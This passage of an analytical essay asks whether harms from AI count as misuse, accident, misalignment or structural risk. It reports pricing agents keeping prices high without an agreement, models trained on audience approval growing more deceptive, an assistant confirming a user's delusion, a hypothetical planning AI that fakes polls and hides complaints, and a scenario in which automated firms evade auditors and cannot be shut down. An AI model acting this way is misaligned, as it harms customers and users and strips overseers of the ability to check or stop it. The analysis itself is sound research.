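Fish and colleagues ran the market with GPT-4 agents 21 times for each of two versions of the instructions, and both versions led to prices and profits above the competitive level. The first version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the second mentioned that a firm usually sells more if it charges less than its competitor. The first version led to substantially higher prices, some of them above the level that a single owner would choose, and to total profits close to the maximum. When the researchers asked, agents given the first version also confirmed that lower prices sell more,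 so the difference seems to have come only from what the instructions emphasized.

The agents' written plans help explain their behaviour. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers rewound the simulation to earlier points, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The agents then set substantially higher prices, so the plans influenced their decisions. Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and when the two firms use different pricing agents.

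Other forms of restraint of competition also appear without an agreement. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and divided the market by specialising, though they had no direct way to communicate.

None of the usual labels fits the pricing agents well. The firms did not ask for harm, so this was not misuse as DeepMind defines it. The agents gave the firms the profits they wanted, so it would be odd to call the outcome a mistake or to say that the agents acted against their users. Structural risk fits better, because the high prices depended on how the two agents responded to each other. But a firm could have restored competition by telling its agent to charge 1.47 and giving up some of its profit. Like the hospitals in the version where patients bear the damage, the firms had no reason to regret the result.

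### Competition for an audience

Pricing agents can harm the public while following their instructions, but competition can also lead an AI system to break its instructions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The instructions for every task required them to remain faithful to the source material.

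El and Zou had a model write two versions of a message, and another AI system, playing an audience of twenty different characters, chose between them. They then trained the model further on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They compared each trained model with the original on new material and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback.

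| Task and problem | Model | Gain over an even split with the original, in percentage points | Messages with the problem before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
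| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one case, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In another, it reported the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. Such errors were still uncommon after training, and Llama's social media posts became both more accurate and more popular.

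The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two versions of Llama trained by different methods, so the trade-off is less clear than the abstract suggests. In the version that produced the sales figure, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. The check for disinformation was also crude, since it counted any number that was not in the source, even if it was true or harmless.

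The result also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar traits instead of with short biographies, misrepresentation and populist language still increased on average, but disinformation in the election task did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. A test with real people supports the gain in sales. Thirty-eight participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the result with simulated customers. The test did not measure whether people would also have rewarded false claims they could check.

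Two labels can apply to these models at once. A sales agent that makes up what a product is made of breaks its instructions, which is misalignment within a single system if we accept DeepMind's very broad idea of what a system knows. The pressure that produced the behaviour is structural if companies that refuse to train on audience approval lose customers to those that do. El and Zou tested the effect of training but did not simulate companies going out of business, so their evidence for the structural label is more indirect.

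A developer can still act on its own. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's service rejected the job as unsafe, but they met no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media. A company that trains its own sales agent could also check the pitches for false claims before using them. It might lose a little of its advantage, but it could stop publishing falsehoods without its competitors' agreement.

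### Advice that people ask for

In these simulations, the researchers decided what counted as a good result. Real conversations, in which people ask for help and may be pleased with what they get, are harder to judge. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that do not reflect their own values, or act in ways that do not fit those values. They call this situational disempowerment.

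This differs from the loss of skill in the hospital example. Sharma and colleagues do not count people as disempowered merely because they rely on satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars. A region could therefore lose all its pharmacists without any individual being disempowered in this sense.

Claude models sorted the conversations by severity, and in a validation test over 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a person's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical case, an assistant confirmed a user's belief in an elaborate plot against them. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development. At a hundred million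 conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort a person's view of reality.

Most of these conversations showed only a potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that the user had acted against their own values. The true figures may be higher, because people who regret a message Claude wrote for them may never return to say so.

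Users often asked for this kind of help, such as whether they were right in a quarrel or exactly what to write to a partner, and many accepted the answer without changes. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of positive ratings than average. This fits the idea that people approve of each step when they take it.

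Approval became less reliable once a distortion had taken effect. Users who had acted against their values or adopted judgments that were not their own gave ratings well below average. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, and most of them continued to believe it. Their approval is poor evidence that the step was acceptable, because they were judging it by the belief the conversation had given them. The ratings also covered whole conversations and came only from users who chose to give them.

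The right label depends on what the assistant did. If it confirmed a delusion, it probably acted against its developer's wishes, which points to misalignment in DeepMind's broad sense. If it wrote a breakup message that the user asked for, it did its job, and the problem was how much of the decision the user had handed over. There could also be a structural problem if companies trained assistants on user approval and lost customers whenever an assistant was less agreeable. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this idea on a preference model, a system that scores possible answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not noticeably raise or lower the share that supported disempowerment.

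How individual conversations with AI might affect a whole society remains largely theoretical. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI systems could outcompete people working alone, even if their work no longer reflected human values. Important parts of the economy and culture might then drift away from what people want, as the gradual disempowerment hypothesis predicts. This study examined each conversation separately, so it could not detect such drift. Researchers would have to follow the same people and organisations for years to find evidence of it.

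## Testing for misuse and accident: intent, foresight and fault

Whether an event counts as misuse or an accident usually depends on what somebody wanted. Judgments about fault also depend on what people expected and what they should have expected. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute for US legislatures, has precise terms for these differences. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Code offers four defined states of mind to replace words such as "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose culpability rules the Code has influenced.

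### Four levels of culpability

The table lists the Code's four levels of culpability, from highest to lowest, and applies each to a hospital that replaces its pharmacists with the AI system.

| Level | State of mind about the harm | A hospital at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the harm is the person's "conscious object" | Switches in order to leave the region without pharmacists |
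| Knowledge | The person is aware that the harm is practically certain to follow | Switches to save money, aware that this will almost certainly destroy the pool of pharmacists |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Sees a serious risk to the pool that the savings do not justify, and switches anyway |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | Never thinks about the pool, although a reasonable manager would have |

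Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved in the same situation.

The difference between purpose and knowledge is the difference between intending a result and foreseeing it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the plan would have failed if the harm had not occurred. A hospital's plan to cripple its neighbours would fail if the region kept its pharmacists, but a plan only to save money could still succeed. The same decision can also involve different states of mind about different results. A hospital dismisses its own pharmacists on purpose, but it may be only negligent about the region losing its pharmacists.

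Google DeepMind's definition of misuse requires that someone meant to cause harm, and people usually call harm an accident only if nobody meant to cause it. Harm that someone foresaw, or should have foreseen, but didn't want lies between a deliberate attack and pure bad luck. Criminal law deals with much of this harm. When a statute doesn't say which state of mind an offence requires, the Code sets the minimum at recklessness, so a court can convict people who never wanted the harm.

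An individually acceptable decision is hard to call reckless or negligent, because both terms apply only to unjustifiable risks. The definition of knowledge doesn't require the risk to be unjustifiable, although a defendant may have a separate justification. If every switch does equal damage, a hospital that understands the figures knows that its own switch will do 9.9 units of damage to its neighbours. Its only defence would be that hospitals may impose such harm on one another, much as they may hire away one another's staff.

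In the threshold version, a hospital that doesn't know its place in the order has a 1% chance of being the one that destroys the pool. The Code sets no percentage for a "substantial" risk, and the nature of the risk counts as well as its degree, so a small chance of a very large loss might qualify. But it would be hard to show that the eightieth hospital deviated grossly from normal conduct when seventy-nine others had already done the same. The Code's standard is the conduct of a law-abiding person, who may be more careful than average, but common practice still influences what seems reasonable. The drift Rasmussen described can therefore lower both the safety margin and the standard for judging people.

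Under the Code, people count as knowing a fact if they are aware that it is highly probable, unless they actually believe it to be false. A manager who strongly suspects that the region's last training course has closed, and avoids finding out, therefore counts as knowing it.

### Misuse as intended harm and as unethical use

Shah and colleagues give two versions of DeepMind's definition of misuse. The version in their summary could include someone who intends the action but is unaware of the harm, but their fuller discussion describes a user who intentionally uses the system "to cause harm", which clearly requires purpose.

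The hospitals' use of the system isn't misuse even under the definition's looser wording. They ask it to check prescriptions, which hurts nobody. The harm comes from dismissing the staff who used to check them. The definition also requires the use to go against the developer's intent, but the developer sold the system for this job.

DeepMind's defences against misuse would not help either. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers try to misuse their own models, reasoning that if they cannot cause harm, an outsider probably cannot either. They add that a real attacker may try much harder than a tester. But no amount of effort would reveal the danger to the hospitals, because a tester working with one hospital would see only correct checks and lower costs. Restricting access would deny a useful and harmless function to customers with honest aims.

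Zwetsloot and Dafoe's wider definition, which covers any unethical use, includes some cases of foreseen harm. Suppose patients bear all the damage and a hospital knows it will be the sixtieth to switch. By switching, it would gain 3 units and patients would lose 1,000. The hospital doesn't want patients to suffer, so this is not misuse in DeepMind's sense, but most people would call the decision unethical. The same goes for someone who sends curl's maintainers an AI-written report without reading it, even if they hope it describes a real flaw.

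A firm is a harder case if it discovers that its pricing agent has been keeping prices high and leaves it running. Its extra profit comes from its customers' loss, so it cannot easily say that it wanted the profit and merely foresaw the loss. If the test is whether the plan would have failed without the harm, the firm is closer than the hospitals to causing harm on purpose.

The wider definition still requires at least one unethical use. If the sixtieth hospital doesn't know its position, its decision is no different from the first hospital's, so blaming only the sixtieth would make the ethics of switching depend on luck. To blame all hundred, we would have to argue that a contribution can be wrong even when the harm would have happened without it, which moral philosophers dispute. It is also hard to say that the hospitals acted unethically as a group, because they never decided anything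 as a group. We have to answer these questions before we can apply the definition, so it cannot settle them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that AI could harm society even if "no one obviously misuses the technology".

### Accidents with and without an error

DeepMind's closest term to "accident" is "mistake". Shah and colleagues require a mistake to consist of a short sequence of outputs, so that the wider social setting stays roughly the same while the system produces them. Their example is a system that mistook a sarcastic remark for serious advice and suggested adding glue to make cheese stick to pizza. The harm to the hospitals doesn't fit this definition, because no output is faulty and the harm takes years. The setting changes completely in that time, since the number of pharmacists is part of it.

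The remedies for mistakes wouldn't reliably prevent this harm, which confirms that this label doesn't fit. A more capable checking system would give hospitals more reason to switch, and every prescription would still pass a safety check. Releasing the system in stages would work only if someone monitored the regional pool of pharmacists, because a trial in ten hospitals would otherwise look like a success.

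Safety engineers have a broader idea of an accident. Erich Grunewald, quoting from memory, said that Nancy Leveson, a leading safety researcher, defines an accident roughly as an "unplanned and undesired loss". He pointed out that people in aviation call every crash an accident, even though everyone knows that some planes will crash and engineers take the risk very seriously.

The region's loss of its pharmacists is an accident by this definition, because nobody planned or wanted it. The definition sets no time limit and doesn't require a malfunction. But the classification is less clear if a hospital foresaw the loss and accepted it, because a loss that someone has budgeted for is arguably planned. It also depends on who has to find the loss undesirable, since the hospitals may be indifferent to it if patients bear all the damage.

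The sociologist Charles Perrow went further in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some systems will produce accidents even if everyone in them is reasonably competent. He attributed this to two features, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that operators do not expect and cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so fast that people have no time to step in. He called such accidents normal, even when they are rare, because they come from the way the system is built.

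This only partly describes the hospitals. They lose their pharmacists slowly and for a simple reason, and they have years to act. Perrow's account better fits the day of the failure. If all hundred hospitals use the same software and it stops working everywhere at once, each will look for help from neighbours in the same position. Perrow also thought that people still had decisions to make even when the system was to blame. He argued that society should abandon nuclear power because its accidents could be catastrophic and were impossible to rule out.

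### Does the word "accident" excuse people?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objected to classifying existential risks from AI, such as human extinction, as either accidents or misuse. He thought that most of this risk was structural, like climate change. Without regulation, he expected companies to release AI systems recklessly or negligently and to ignore the harm to others. He argued that calling the resulting disaster an accident would excuse people who "should have known better". In his view, neither good intentions nor a failure to predict exactly how a system goes wrong is an excuse.

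Krueger thought that "misuse" was no better, because it suggests that someone wanted the disaster. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He later added that he objected mainly to treating "misuse" and "accident" as the only options.

Several AI safety researchers replied that people are blamed for accidents all the time. John Wentworth associated the word "accident" with an obvious risk that nobody had dealt with, as in many industrial accidents. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who closes his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and accidentally crashes into a shop. He also noted that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame, despite having "accident" in its name.

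Byrnes also thought the distinction was useful. When he talks about AI killing everyone, newcomers often assume he means somebody using AI to do it on purpose, even after he repeatedly tells them otherwise. He wanted a short name for disasters that the people who turned the system on did not want. Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident".

Rob Bensinger defended the distinction as one between harm that developers intended and harm they did not. Krueger asked whether "intend" meant that they sought the outcome or merely that it was a known or predictable result of their behaviour. In the Code's terms, he was asking whether Bensinger meant purpose alone or also included knowledge and perhaps recklessness. Much of the disagreement depends on the answer, because a disaster that developers foresaw but did not seek can be an accident only if "unintended" does not also mean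 unforeseen.

Another participant proposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness" or "gross negligence". Bensinger expected this to backfire, because researchers who didn't feel reckless would think the warning wasn't about them. He also expected it to shift the discussion from the properties of the AI to the developers' psychology. He thought the real problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor.

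Rohin Shah, later the first author of DeepMind's scheme, argued that Krueger's preferred term, "structural", could excuse more than "accident" does. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 Max accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. He agreed that "accident" suggests blamelessness when nobody is releasing a product. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that discourage care.

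Both sides offered only examples of how people use the word "accident". Byrnes's examples show that it can describe events for which someone is to blame, but not that listeners usually understand it that way. Olivier Coutu replied that people who work in road safety are abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody was at fault. Byrnes accepted that its meaning might vary between fields or regions.

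Krueger's objection to pairing "misuse" with "accident" is stronger than his objection to the word "accident" itself. Those two categories leave no separate place for harm that someone foresaw and accepted, which is the kind he expects AI companies to cause. But he assumes that the companies will behave recklessly or negligently. If the hospitals could not reasonably have known better, calling the harm an accident excuses nobody who deserves blame.

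Shah's concern about the term "structural" was also well founded. The 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues includes a diagram that describes structural risks as harms where "no single agent is at fault". The written definition is more careful because it concerns prevention rather than blame. It requires only that a change in one party's conduct would not have prevented the harm. A harm can meet that condition even when a hospital is at fault, for instance because it switched after learning that the pool was about to collapse.

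### Uber's fatal crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

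| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | An object that it took for a vehicle | The car kept its speed of about 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | An unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle, with several changes | The software discarded the object's earlier positions at each change, so it did not predict that the object would cross |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane | It planned to steer around the object |
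| 1.2 | A bicycle directly in the car's path | It suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The same bicycle, still in the path | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | – | The operator took the wheel, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. If the danger remained after that second, the software was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent a collision, not just to make one less severe.

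Volvo's own emergency braking was also off, because it shut down automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated twenty versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. With this braking on, the car avoided her in seventeen simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Before the NTSB had finished its report on the crash, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. On this account, market competition and career pressures helped cause what looked like a technical accident.

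Uber told investigators that it had disabled emergency braking to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior", according to Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*. Uber and Volvo also told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the car's brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from two systems. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo to set priorities for the brakes.

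These explanations are compatible. A company under pressure may accept a technical obstacle that it would otherwise have fixed. But the evidence for the pressure comes largely from press reports. Business Insider interviewed employees who described questionable decisions by the people who built the car. Answering a question from staff, Uber's chief executive and the head of the unit played down this account and implied that it was not factual.

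The fear of unnecessary braking was about safety as well as appearances. The NTSB lists thirty-seven earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, and in twenty-five of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. A car that often brakes hard for no reason could cause more such collisions.

Uber could defend several of its decisions in this way, but together they removed most of the protection. In autumn 2017, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber thought one person could do both jobs because a new tablet had made it easier to record events. According to Business Insider, a safety driver emailed the head of the unit with worries about the change. With hard braking restricted and Volvo's system off, avoiding a crash then depended on the remaining operator. On the night of the crash, her phone was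 streaming a television show, and she had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

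Uber did not misuse the car in DeepMind's sense, since nobody wanted to hurt Herzberg. Under the wider definition, the operator's conduct could count as misuse, because she watched a screen against company policy when her job was to prevent a collision. "Mistake" fits the software well, because it produced a short sequence of outputs and did not predict where Herzberg was going.

Two of the NTSB's findings roughly match different levels of culpability. The board found that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" from its software's limits, which suggests that the company knew of a risk and did too little about it. The board also found that Uber did not adequately recognise how easily operators stop paying attention to an automated system, which is closer to negligence. Neither finding establishes a gross deviation from accepted conduct.

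Reports of warnings strengthen the case that Uber could have foreseen a serious crash. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes a leaked email to top managers about frequent accidents. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that the manager gave the warning just days before Herzberg's death. However, the warning does not show that anyone expected this particular failure.

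Competition may well have made the crash more likely, but the crash was not a structural harm by DeepMind's definition, because Uber alone could have prevented it by changing its conduct. The company later restored the second operator, kept Volvo's braking on and stopped suppressing its own system's braking. It also changed how its software predicts people's movements. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are right that changing the incentives could also prevent similar crashes at other companies.

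The NTSB published its findings as a "Highway Accident Report". The agency does not assign fault or blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil claims for damages. Investigators can therefore call the crash an accident without deciding who was to blame, which supports Byrnes and Shah's view of the word "accident".

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. A September 2010 joint report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that an investment company had used an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against falling prices. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

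High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. Other firms' systems stopped trading because prices were moving strangely, which left even fewer buyers. Futures stopped falling after an automatic safeguard halted trading in them for five seconds.

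Each firm could give a good reason for what its program did. A fund may protect itself against losses, and it is sensible for a trader to stop trading if they suspect that the data are wrong. The crash was an accident in Leveson's sense, and it fits Perrow's description much better than the hospital case does, because the programs affected one another in unexpected ways and faster than people could react.

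The crash is harder to classify under DeepMind's categories. Shah and colleagues assume that the social setting stays roughly constant during a mistake, but here the programs were changing the market from one second to the next. Their fuller description of structural risk concerns causes that last long enough for people to counteract them, and a few minutes is hardly long enough. Their shorter definition might fit, but only if no single firm could have prevented the crash. A price limit on the one large sale might have prevented it.

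There was also deliberate wrongdoing in the market that day. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, with placing large orders he intended to cancel, to mislead other traders about demand. He pleaded guilty the following year. He meant to move prices for his own profit, but not necessarily to make the market collapse, and researchers disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash. His conduct was misuse of a trading program under either definition. The crash as a whole doesn't fit that label, because most of the selling came from firms that were not trying to deceive anyone.

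## Testing for misalignment: obedient systems and a bad collective result

The hospitals lost their pharmacists even though the software never malfunctioned. Some people would still call this outcome misaligned because nobody wanted it, including the hospitals and their patients. Whether they are right depends on whether they are describing the software or the whole arrangement of hospitals, insurers and training courses around it.

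### What an inspector can find in a model

Shah and colleagues treat misalignment as a property of the model. They call behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. Some of these reasons lie in the training, as when the people who rate a model's answers give higher marks to answers that match their own views. Others lie in the model itself, which may contain a part that detects how the user feels about an argument and shifts the model's verdict to match. Engineers could find such a part with a probe, a small program that learns to read a particular fact from the model's internal activity.

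Since the causes lie in the model and its training, Shah and colleagues conclude that examining the model is enough to assess whether it is misaligned, at least for specific inputs. Assessing misuse, mistakes and structural risks also requires looking at the setting in which the system works. This leads to their approach, which they call informed oversight. If overseers know everything the system "knew" when it produced an output, and correctly endorse the output in light of that knowledge, they have ruled out misalignment. Shah and colleagues admit that nobody knows whether this will work in practice for very capable systems.

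Suppose an inspector applies this test to one hospital's software. She finds that it rejected one prescription because two of the drugs are dangerous together, and that it approved another with a dose that suited the patient's weight and kidney function. The training did not reward the software for approving too many or too few prescriptions. The model does not include the number of pharmacists left in the region, which would not affect whether a dose is right.

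The inspector then visits the other ninety-nine hospitals and finds nothing wrong. All hundred reports are correct, and the region still loses its pharmacists. The loss depends on how many hospitals have dismissed their staff, which she could not learn by examining any model more closely.

An example from Shah and colleagues shows how much the classification of a harm depends on how it came about. An AI system helps to plan a new city and gives every neighbourhood the same layout. It knows that most people would dislike the plan but believes they would agree if they knew better, so it invents polls in favour and hides complaints. This system is clearly misaligned. But suppose each neighbourhood's council had separately asked an honest planning system for the cheapest layout, and all had accepted the same answer. The city would look the same and its residents might dislike it just as much,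 but an inspector would find no deception or hidden goal.

The test is harder to apply when an AI system gives advice about the decision. Suppose a hospital asks a general-purpose assistant whether to dismiss its pharmacists. The assistant may have learned that a small profession can collapse when employers stop hiring. If it recommends dismissing them without mentioning this, it has left out a harm that it could have predicted. Whether that counts as misalignment depends on whether its designers would endorse advice that serves the hospital and ignores its neighbours, and a company that sells management advice might well endorse it. Under informed oversight, an aligned assistant would answer honestly if the hospital asked about the plan's main side effects, but the hospital might not ask, or might dismiss the pharmacists anyway.

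Shah and colleagues list among the structural risks the possibility that AI systems will take over more and more political and economic responsibilities until humanity gradually loses control. They do not try to fit harm on this scale into their definition of misalignment.

### Alignment of economies, cultures and states

Other researchers apply the word "alignment" to society itself. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use it for the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, whether that system is an AI model or an economy. One of the paper's six authors is David Krueger, who had earlier objected to dividing AI disasters into accidents and misuse. The paper describes a catastrophe in which no AI system has to rebel and AI capabilities need not jump suddenly. Its argument has six steps:

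1. People take part in large systems such as economies and governments, which broadly give them what they want, though nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
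4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment can spread. A company can use its wealth to influence policy, for instance, and then use the policy to become wealthier.
6. If several systems drift far enough together, people could lose the power to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

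Most of the argument rests on implicit alignment. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which depends on the work of farmers, agricultural scientists, drivers and baristas, most of whom act in their own interest. The customer can pay because she does useful work too. Wages have made up about 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The economy therefore responds to people's needs largely because people do the work and spend the money. If AI did the work, people would receive less of the money, and companies would have less reason to produce what people need.

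Explicit influence also often depends on people being needed. Strikes work because employers need workers, and boycotts work because companies need consumers' money. An employer with capable machines could ignore a strike, and a company that sold mainly to other automated companies could ignore a boycott.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about states. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, run the administration and fight wars, which has given even autocratic rulers a reason to invest in schools and allow some rights. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep representing its citizens.

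An ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers. The paper gives a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, these posts became training data, and models from other companies now easily adopt the same manner.

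The claim about implicit alignment is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, nobody has seen a society without it. Oil-producing countries offer a rough comparison, since their governments can raise money without relying much on their citizens' work. Many are autocracies, which fits the argument. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and still is, so strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens for money. However, Norway still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, while the paper concerns a state that might not need them for any of these roles.

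### Why each step would look reasonable

Kulveit and colleagues describe economic pressures like those on the hospitals. A company that insists on human oversight would fall behind companies that hand decisions to faster and cheaper systems. Employers pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human staff, but have few equivalent obligations for AI. A trained model can be copied in moments, while a person needs years to learn a profession. When people expect machines to take over a task, they stop learning it and employers stop teaching it, so the machines become necessary sooner. This happened with pharmacy, where students avoided the courses because the job was disappearing.

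People might not feel the loss for a long time. In the paper's simplified model, AI gradually takes over all tasks, and wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. A worker who judged by her pay would therefore see no reason to object early on. The paper calls the milder outcome relative disempowerment: people stay rich through investments or state payments while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In the severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that appears to be thriving.

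This explains why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would not be enough. A system that faithfully serves a company helps it cut staff and lobby for looser rules if the company wants that, and one that faithfully serves a government helps it even after the government has stopped needing its citizens. People who refuse to hand over decisions "will eventually be displaced by those who do not", according to the paper, so the designers and owners who control the most AI would tend to be those who had handed over the most decisions.

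### Many people and many AI systems

Andrew Critch and David Krueger had already separated these problems in 2020, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. They sorted the ways people delegate tasks to AI by the number of people and the number of systems involved. The table applies their four combinations to health care.

| People who delegate | AI systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
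| One | One | One hospital manager and one system that checks prescriptions |
| One | Several | The same manager with separate systems for checking, ordering and staffing |
| Several | One | A region's hospitals that share one system and disagree about its settings |
| Several | Several | A hundred hospitals with a system each, whose decisions affect one another |

The inspector's test belongs in the first row, and the loss of the pharmacists in the last. Shah and colleagues say their narrow definition excludes most harms from failures of this last kind of alignment, which they would mainly call structural risks. The two groups therefore largely agree about which problems exist but disagree about whether to call them all alignment problems.

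Many-to-many alignment also raises the question of whose wishes count, which hardly comes up with one manager and one system. If the hospitals bear the damage, they all end up worse off, and almost everyone would agree that the result is misaligned. If patients bear it, the arrangement serves the hospitals well but the patients badly. The definition in *Gradual Disempowerment* covers what humans want "individually or collectively", but it doesn't settle how to combine conflicting wishes. One could add up gains and losses, give every person a vote, or give patients a veto. These methods might lead to the same conclusion about the hospitals but would lead to different conclusions in many other cases.

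### The Production Web

The best-known story about many-to-many failure is the Production Web, from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021). It describes how humanity might die out through the use of AI without any single person or system being the cause.

The scenario begins when technology companies sell software that studies a business and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, and businesses that do not automate their decisions fall behind. The most automated businesses, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, start to trade mainly with one another because they can close deals faster. One of these businesses develops a version of the software that can write software and improve the original product. Within a few years, most of these companies have no human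 workers, and the workers who left received generous retirement packages.

The companies sell people so many goods at such low prices that it is hard to show a court they have harmed anyone. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow, and auditors lose the records they would need to follow the companies' activity. Even the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the businesses serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people are certain something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies gradually use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

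Critch then changed who does what in the story, but all four versions end the same way. In the second, engineers automate their work before managers do. In the third, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. The fourth uses digital currency and takes little more than a year.

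He used these variations to introduce what he called a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because someone who wanders off for a moment will catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. If you wanted to stop one member from eating there, it might be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else.

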